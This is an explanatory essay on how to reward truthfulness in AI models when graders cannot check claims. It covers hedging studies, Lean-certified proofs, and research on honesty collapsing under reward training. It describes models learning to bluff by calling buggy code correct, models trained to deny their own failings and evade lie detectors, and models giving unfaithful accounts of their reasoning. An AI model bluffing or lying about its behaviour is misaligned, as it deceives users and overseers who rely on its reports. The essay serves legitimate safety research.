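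In work from 2026, the model more often leaves out doubtful material. Luo and colleagues' model does this, which somewhat lowers its recall. Hedging would have kept some of the lost information. If a model is 40% sure that the city is Lyon, leaving it out protects a reader who would have repeated it as fact, but a biographer who would have checked the parish registers anyway loses a lead.

Words also convey probability less precisely than numbers. In the 1950s, colleagues of the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent jointly wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When he asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A model's "may" could be calibrated to how the average reader understands the word and still mislead many individual readers.

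### How readers react to doubt

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Hedging can therefore help readers, but how much it helps depends on the wording.

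*What large language models know and what people think they know*, by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), compared people's estimates of a model's accuracy with its actual accuracy. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its normal explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence matched the model's accuracy more closely (reliability), and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones (resolution). Adding the same caveat to every answer could not have improved resolution.

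Readers may dislike expressions of uncertainty even when these help them. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined the comparisons that developers use to train models on human preferences, and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. The models they tested rarely expressed uncertainty unless asked. When prompted to state their confidence, the models got an average of 47% of their confident answers wrong.

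### Will every statement come with a caveat?

Evans and colleagues, who proposed penalising negligent falsehoods, expected the objection that AI systems would add caveats to every statement, because developers could be penalised for errors but not for caveats. They reply that users will prefer systems that avoid needless caveats, which will give developers a reason to leave them out.

The evidence supports the first half of this reply. Raters mark hedged answers down, and the leading models show no sign of refusing or qualifying everything. Claude Fable 5.1 attempts about nine in ten of the hardest questions Artificial Analysis could write. Short factual questions are a limited guide to how models write longer answers, but these results don't support the fear that models are becoming too cautious.

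The second half of the reply is weaker because it assumes that users dislike needless caveats but accept the ones they need. Kim and colleagues' participants gave better answers when the system expressed uncertainty, but they trusted it less. Zhou and colleagues' raters penalised expressions of uncertainty in general. A developer who follows such preferences will remove useful warnings along with useless ones. People might come to value a careful model after a confident one has misled them a few times, but experiments in which people use a system only once can't test this.

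The effect of competition also depends on whether users notice the errors. A programmer finds out within minutes that a function doesn't exist, and will soon prefer a model that labels its guesses. Someone who is wrongly told that a chemist was born in Lyon may never find out, so a model that states this guess as fact loses nothing with that reader. For claims like this, a developer could use a score based on truth to decide which ones need a caveat, and use readers' preferences only to choose how to word it.

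## What happens to claims the grader cannot check?

Scoring a model on truth requires a grader who can find out what is true, but models now make claims that few graders could check. Evans and colleagues described the resulting dilemma in 2021. Suppose an AI system understands a topic better than its evaluators and makes a claim they can't verify. If they penalise it, users lose whatever the system knows better than people do, but if they accept it, the system can lie freely.

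At the time this was mostly a worry about the future, because a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost any question. Where a program predicted better than the experts, as AlphaFold did with the shapes of proteins, scientists could still test individual predictions in the laboratory.

The same dilemma arises in training when no reference can settle a claim. As with the obscure person in the earlier calculation, rewarding only supported claims teaches the model to say nothing. If training instead penalises only contradicted claims, the model learns to say anything that no reference contradicts, whether or not it is true.

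For questions that evaluators can't settle, Evans and colleagues suggest a partial solution: penalise only overconfident answers. A system could write that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, and that many people disagree, but it would be penalised for stating flatly that they have no effect. This suits open questions in economics but is less useful when the system knows the answer, because a mathematician wants to know whether a theorem is proved, not whether it seems true.

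### The Riemann hypothesis before and after checking

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and the model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of it every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, but no paper to read. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

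A grader who penalised unverified claims would have marked down the claim to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, although that claim was true. Accepting unverified claims would have meant also accepting a 940-page human-written proof of the hypothesis, which appeared the same day. Readers using AI models reported problems in that draft within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

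By the next day, the Lean proof was no longer a claim that graders had to take on trust. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematics library, Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
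- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Nobody had to understand the proof to do any of this.

### A model's report about its own reasoning

No tool checks a model's account of how it reached an answer the way Lean checks a proof. Suppose a model recommends one of two job applicants and explains that it chose her for her experience. An employer can check how much experience she has, but not whether that was the model's reason. Evans and colleagues call such statements self-regarding. "I don't know" is also a self-regarding statement, so a grader who gives credit for abstaining usually takes the model's word that it doesn't know.

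*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) requires a good self-report to match what the model does and to be caused by the process it describes. A model that has learned that people usually hire for experience might give the right reason by luck, just as it might correctly guess where Bush studied.

Models often fail the requirement of accuracy as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers one explanation, that models learn from human text how people explain their decisions and may reproduce that instead of describing their own computation. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In psychology experiments from the 1970s, participants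 confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

Researchers can test some self-reports indirectly, by asking a model what it would do in a situation and then putting it in that situation. One study in the survey found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests the first model had some information about itself that an observer lacked. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

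Explanations are harder to test than predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the existing tests don't suit explanations, partly because asking for an explanation can change the decision, and partly because the same prompt can produce a different answer and explanation each time.

### When a grader can check only one of two answers

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what models learn when a grader can confirm one answer but has to accept the other without proof. In their code task, a model reads a short Python function and a description of what it should do, then decides whether the function is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must give a counterexample (an input on which the function fails), which a checking program then tests. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because a function that passes a thousand tests may fail the next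 one.

For example, one function should return *a* + (*n* − 1)*d*, the *n*th term of a sequence that starts at *a* and rises by *d* each time. The buggy version has *n* − 2 in place of *n* − 1. With *a* = 1, *n* = 5 and *d* = 2, it returns 7 instead of 9, so the checker accepts these inputs as a counterexample.

The reward has three possible values:

- *b* for answering "correct", whether or not the function is correct;
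- *r* for answering "buggy" with a counterexample that the checker accepts;
- 0 for answering "buggy" without one.

The researchers had hidden tests that would have exposed the buggy functions, but deliberately left them out of the reward, so that each buggy function stood for one whose bug the tests miss. Answering "correct" about a buggy function is then a bluff that always earns *b*. If the model instead looks for a counterexample and succeeds with probability *p*, it earns *pr* on average. The baseline prediction is that honesty survives training when

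*pr / b > 1*

One of the two code models, a version of Qwen with 3 billion parameters, had a success rate of 0.735 before this training, and *b* was 0.3. With *r* at 0.51, an attempt earns 0.37 on average, compared with 0.3 for a bluff. If the model bluffs four times and makes four attempts on a buggy function, the group's average is about 0.34. The attempts tend to score above that average, so they become more likely. With *r* at 0.388, an attempt earns only 0.285 on average, so the bluffs become more likely instead.

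The earlier threshold for abstaining is a special case in which "I don't know" earns its reward without being checked. With a 3-point penalty for errors, adding 3 points to every reward gives *b* = 3 and *r* = 4, and so the same threshold of 0.75. The addition doesn't change which answers beat the average.

### How well the baseline rule worked

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions. Two used the code task with different models, and one used school mathematics problems with the option of abstaining. The other four used logic puzzles, in which a model gets facts and rules and decides whether a conclusion follows. For the puzzles, honesty is the share of impossible conclusions that the model recognises as impossible, and for code it is the share of buggy functions that the model calls buggy. A training run "collapsed" if honesty ended at 20% or less and "survived" if it ended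 at 60% or more.

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed in any condition. This is a good result for a rule that uses only a success rate measured before training, but it is less impressive for code, where three of the runs above 1 didn't reach 60% either. The table gives the final results for code. Training lasted 100 steps, except for the Phi run at 1.25, which lasted 200.

| Ratio *pr/b* | Qwen: buggy functions called buggy | Qwen: correct functions called correct | Phi-3.5: buggy functions called buggy | Phi-3.5: correct functions called correct |
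|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct functions buggy. Under the baseline rule, a higher reward for the honest answer should only help, but the rule leaves out the correct functions, for which the unchecked answer is right.

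### The correction for correct functions

On a correct function, "correct" earns *b* and "buggy" earns nothing, so training pushes the model towards "correct", as it should. But the same weights produce the verdicts on buggy functions, so the push carries over to them. With this effect included, a training step makes the model more honest, to a first approximation, when

*p̃r / b > 1 + κ*

where *p̃* is the success rate weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. For code,

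*κ = s × (undecided correct functions) / (undecided buggy functions)*

A function counts as fully undecided if the model calls it buggy half the time, and not at all if the model always gives the same verdict. The factor *s* measures how far a training step on correct functions moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to a step on other buggy functions. (In the logic puzzles, a proved answer earns more than a bluff, which makes *κ* larger.)

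For both code models, *κ* started between 0.9 and 1.0, so in terms of the plain success rate, *pr/b* must exceed about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the start. As training continues, the model settles on "correct" for most correct functions, *κ* shrinks, and the threshold falls back towards 1.

This explains an early dip in honesty. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy functions that the Qwen model called buggy fell from 66% to 0% after 30 steps, then rose to 39%. In the easier logic puzzles, honesty at ratios just above 1 fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered. A developer who stopped a run during the dip might wrongly conclude that the reward was training the model to bluff.

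To test the explanation, the researchers trained the Qwen model on buggy functions alone. The dip disappeared, and after 10 steps the model labeled 92% of buggy functions as buggy, compared with 26% when training included correct ones. But by step 30, it also labeled every correct function as buggy.

The ceiling has the same cause. When *r* is high enough, the push towards "buggy" from the buggy functions outweighs the push towards "correct" from the correct ones. Measurements before training put this point at a ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2 for code, so almost no ratio avoids both the dip and the ceiling. Even a ratio of 2 improved the verdicts only a little. Training raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 73% to 76.5%, counting buggy and correct functions equally.

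Choosing *b* raises Evans and colleagues' dilemma again. If *b* is 0, the model gets no reward for recognising a correct function, and the formula predicts that it will learn to call everything buggy. If *b* is above *pr*, the model learns to call everything correct. No compromise is needed when a checker can confirm both answers. In the logic puzzles, a model can prove that a conclusion follows, or show that it doesn't by listing everything that does. Models rewarded only for valid proofs and lists stayed 90% to 99.5% honest.

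### The race below the threshold

A run that starts slightly below the threshold can still recover, because the success rate *p* changes during training. The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at making them. Honesty recovers if *pr* rises above *b* while the model still makes attempts. If the model stops making attempts before then, the collapse looks permanent.

The researchers compared this with a "lottery" that rewarded attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. The average reward was the same at the start, but the model could not increase it by improving. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, four of the runs with a checker collapsed, compared with all nine of the lottery runs, so checking does more than set the average reward.

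This suggests starting with a high reward and then cutting it. In the easier logic puzzles, the researchers trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate from 0.77 to 0.87, then cut the ratio to 0.95. The new ratio was 1.06 when calculated with the improved success rate, and the model stayed at least 89% honest. Models trained at 0.95 from the start fell to between 6% and 48% honest before recovering.

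The schedule made a bigger difference in the harder puzzles. Three runs that began with a phase that rewarded only valid proofs and lists never fell below 67% honesty after the cut. Three runs without that phase fell to between 4% and 15%, and ended between 20% and 47%. Nobody has yet shown that the schedule works for code, where the ceiling limits how much reward the first phase can give.

### Does a collapsed model still represent the truth?

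Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the easier logic puzzles. They later applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed. Given one conclusion that followed from the rules and one that didn't, the probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models therefore still encoded the difference even though their answers no longer showed it, so the researchers call the behaviour bluffing.

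The probe would still have been a poor lie detector. Training had shifted the scores, so at its original cut-off the probe labelled 55% to 98% of the impossible conclusions as following from the rules, in line with the models' false answers. An inspector would need some puzzles with known answers to find the new cut-off. The result also doesn't show that the models used the distinction when choosing an answer.

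These models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and training lasted at most 200 steps. The tasks were also narrow. The model chose between two verdicts, or between answering and abstaining, whereas a biography contains many claims. Each code result comes from a single run, and near the threshold, runs that differed only in data order ended differently. The exact ratios may not carry over to larger models. The basic incentive probably will, because it depends only on an unchecked answer earning a higher reward than an honest attempt.

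### Asking for a certificate

A counterexample and a Lean proof are certificates, meaning evidence that a grader can check without knowing as much as the model. They come closest to solving the dilemma, because the grader can reward knowledge it doesn't have without trusting the model.

The grader still has to know what the certificate proves. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ + bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An expert would notice this quickly, but the statement in a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed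 to have checked them all carefully.

He also examined the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. For instance, one paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a grader who only looked for Lean code would have counted all 290 theorems as proved.

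Rejecting everything that lacks a certificate also throws out correct work. About 55% of the papers, roughly 400, had no Lean code, and by mid-November their authors had retracted three of them because of a sign error. A grader who rejected every uncertified paper would have avoided those three but lost everything that is right in the others.

Some mathematicians want more than a certificate that a proof is correct. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", since he hasn't studied the proofs himself. His phrase fairly describes what most people do when they accept a certificate. Relying on authority in this way matters less in grading, where the question is whether the claim is true, than in mathematics, where people also want to know why it is true.

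Most claims have no certificate. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give the example of a claim that a drug target is promising, which nobody knows how to turn into a formal statement. They also warn that requiring checkable formats may exclude sound intuitions that are hard to formalise. For ordinary facts, the closest thing to a certificate is a citation, but HalluHard showed that models often cite real papers that don't contain the claim.

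### Verdicts that can change later

Evans and colleagues recommend that evaluators mark many verdicts as provisional and keep reviewing them. If a penalised claim turns out to be true, evaluators could remove the penalty or even reverse it. In the Riemann hypothesis example, they would have needed to correct the verdict after one day.

Whether this encourages a model to state true claims that can't yet be checked depends on how often people later confirm them. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to such a claim. The grader deducts 1 point for stating it, but replaces the penalty with a reward of 1 point if someone later confirms it. If people eventually confirm 30% of such claims that are true, the chance of a reward is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and stating the claim scores 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46 on average. The model still scores better by leaving the claim out. Stating it improves the average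 score only if people confirm more than 56% of the true ones.

A grader could instead give a claim 0 points until the truth is known. That is fairer to true claims, but it favours inventions that will never be exposed. For example, making up a forecast for next week is riskier than making up a detail about Vannevar Bush's breakfast, which no one will be able to disprove.

A regulator can refund a fine, but a penalty in training changes the model's weights, so the developer has to make up for it in later training. Reddy and Karmakar tested a version of this problem in which a learned grader predicts whether the model's work will succeed and real outcomes arrive later. With a fixed grader, the model's predicted score rose while its actual performance fell by 90%. Continually retraining the grader on real outcomes for 10% of the work left actual performance six times higher than with the fixed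 grader. This method needs real outcomes, which running code provides within seconds but many historical claims never get. An alarm meant to show when the grader had drifted from reality also failed its first test.

### Follow-up questions

Evans and colleagues propose "truthfulness amplification," in which users question a system further about claims they can't check. If a model says that Bush was an undergraduate at Yale, a user could ask, "Would I change my mind about this if I researched it for a day?" Even if the model has no source, the question keeps it from being vague about whether one exists. Users could also ask whether a firm of independent auditors would judge the conversation misleading. That question has a clear right answer if the auditors publish enough rulings.

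Asking what an investigation would find turns a hard-to-check claim into a prediction. Someone has to carry out some of these investigations, because otherwise the predictions are unchecked too.

Follow-up questions can also expose honest mistakes. If a model has a 10% chance of error on each of three related questions and the errors are independent, it will get all three wrong 0.1% of the time. But if all three answers rest on the same misprint, it will get them all wrong 10% of the time, and the wrong answers will be consistent with each other.

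Deliberate deception is a bigger problem, because a model that lies in its first answer can lie in the next. Evans and colleagues hope that evaluators can find systems that never lie to cover an earlier failing, and suggest using automated questioning to search for violations. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built models to lie about their failings in *Did you lie?*. One model invents academic citations in answers about AI safety, and another assumes that the user is a woman. The second model uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked directly.

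The AI Security Institute researchers tested whether lie detectors could catch such denials. Three detectors used the models' activations or the probabilities of their words. On models that had only been told to lie, these detectors' median accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the specially trained models, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but this overstates its performance, because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

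The experiment shows that a denial is weak evidence when the model might have been trained to give it. It doesn't show how often ordinary models deny their behaviour, because these models learned to do so from examples written for that purpose. The same caution applies to simple requests for a confession, such as when *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asks models whether their last response contained any inaccurate or biased statements.

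A grader can also compare the answers of several models instead of questioning one. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict what other models will answer. Training with this reward recovered most of the accuracy that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost when researchers trained it to deceive, even though the predictions came from a model with 135 million parameters and no answer key. The method relies on true answers being easier to predict from one another than false ones. If all the models had learned the same popular misconception, the method would reward them for repeating it.

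### Trusting a model because of its record

People often trust an expert on matters they can't check because she has been right about matters they can. Evans and colleagues consider a similar hope for AI, that training a model to answer checkable questions truthfully will also make it truthful on questions that can't be checked. They say it is very unclear whether this would work.

In the code task, after training at a ratio of 0.95, the Phi model recognised only 3% of buggy functions. Yet when it did offer a counterexample, the checker accepted it 85% of the time, up from 71% before training. Judged by its checkable claims, the model would seem to have become more reliable, even though it had almost stopped making them.

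A record is better evidence if the model can't predict which claims someone will check. Many claims can be settled with a lot of work, so a grader could pick a few at random and investigate them thoroughly. In the code task, suppose the grader ran the hidden tests on one "correct" verdict in ten and gave no reward if they exposed a bug. A bluff would then earn 0.27 on average instead of 0.3. That is less than the 0.285 the Qwen model earned for an honest attempt at a ratio of 0.95, so by the baseline rule the model should remain honest at that ratio, where it previously had not. The correct functions would still cause an early dip in honesty.

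Random checks don't work on claims that are impossible to verify. When the claim is a model's account of its own reasoning, researchers can instead check the model's predictions about its behaviour. A model that has predicted its behaviour well deserves somewhat more trust when it explains a decision. How much more is unknown, because a model could learn to predict what it will do without learning why.
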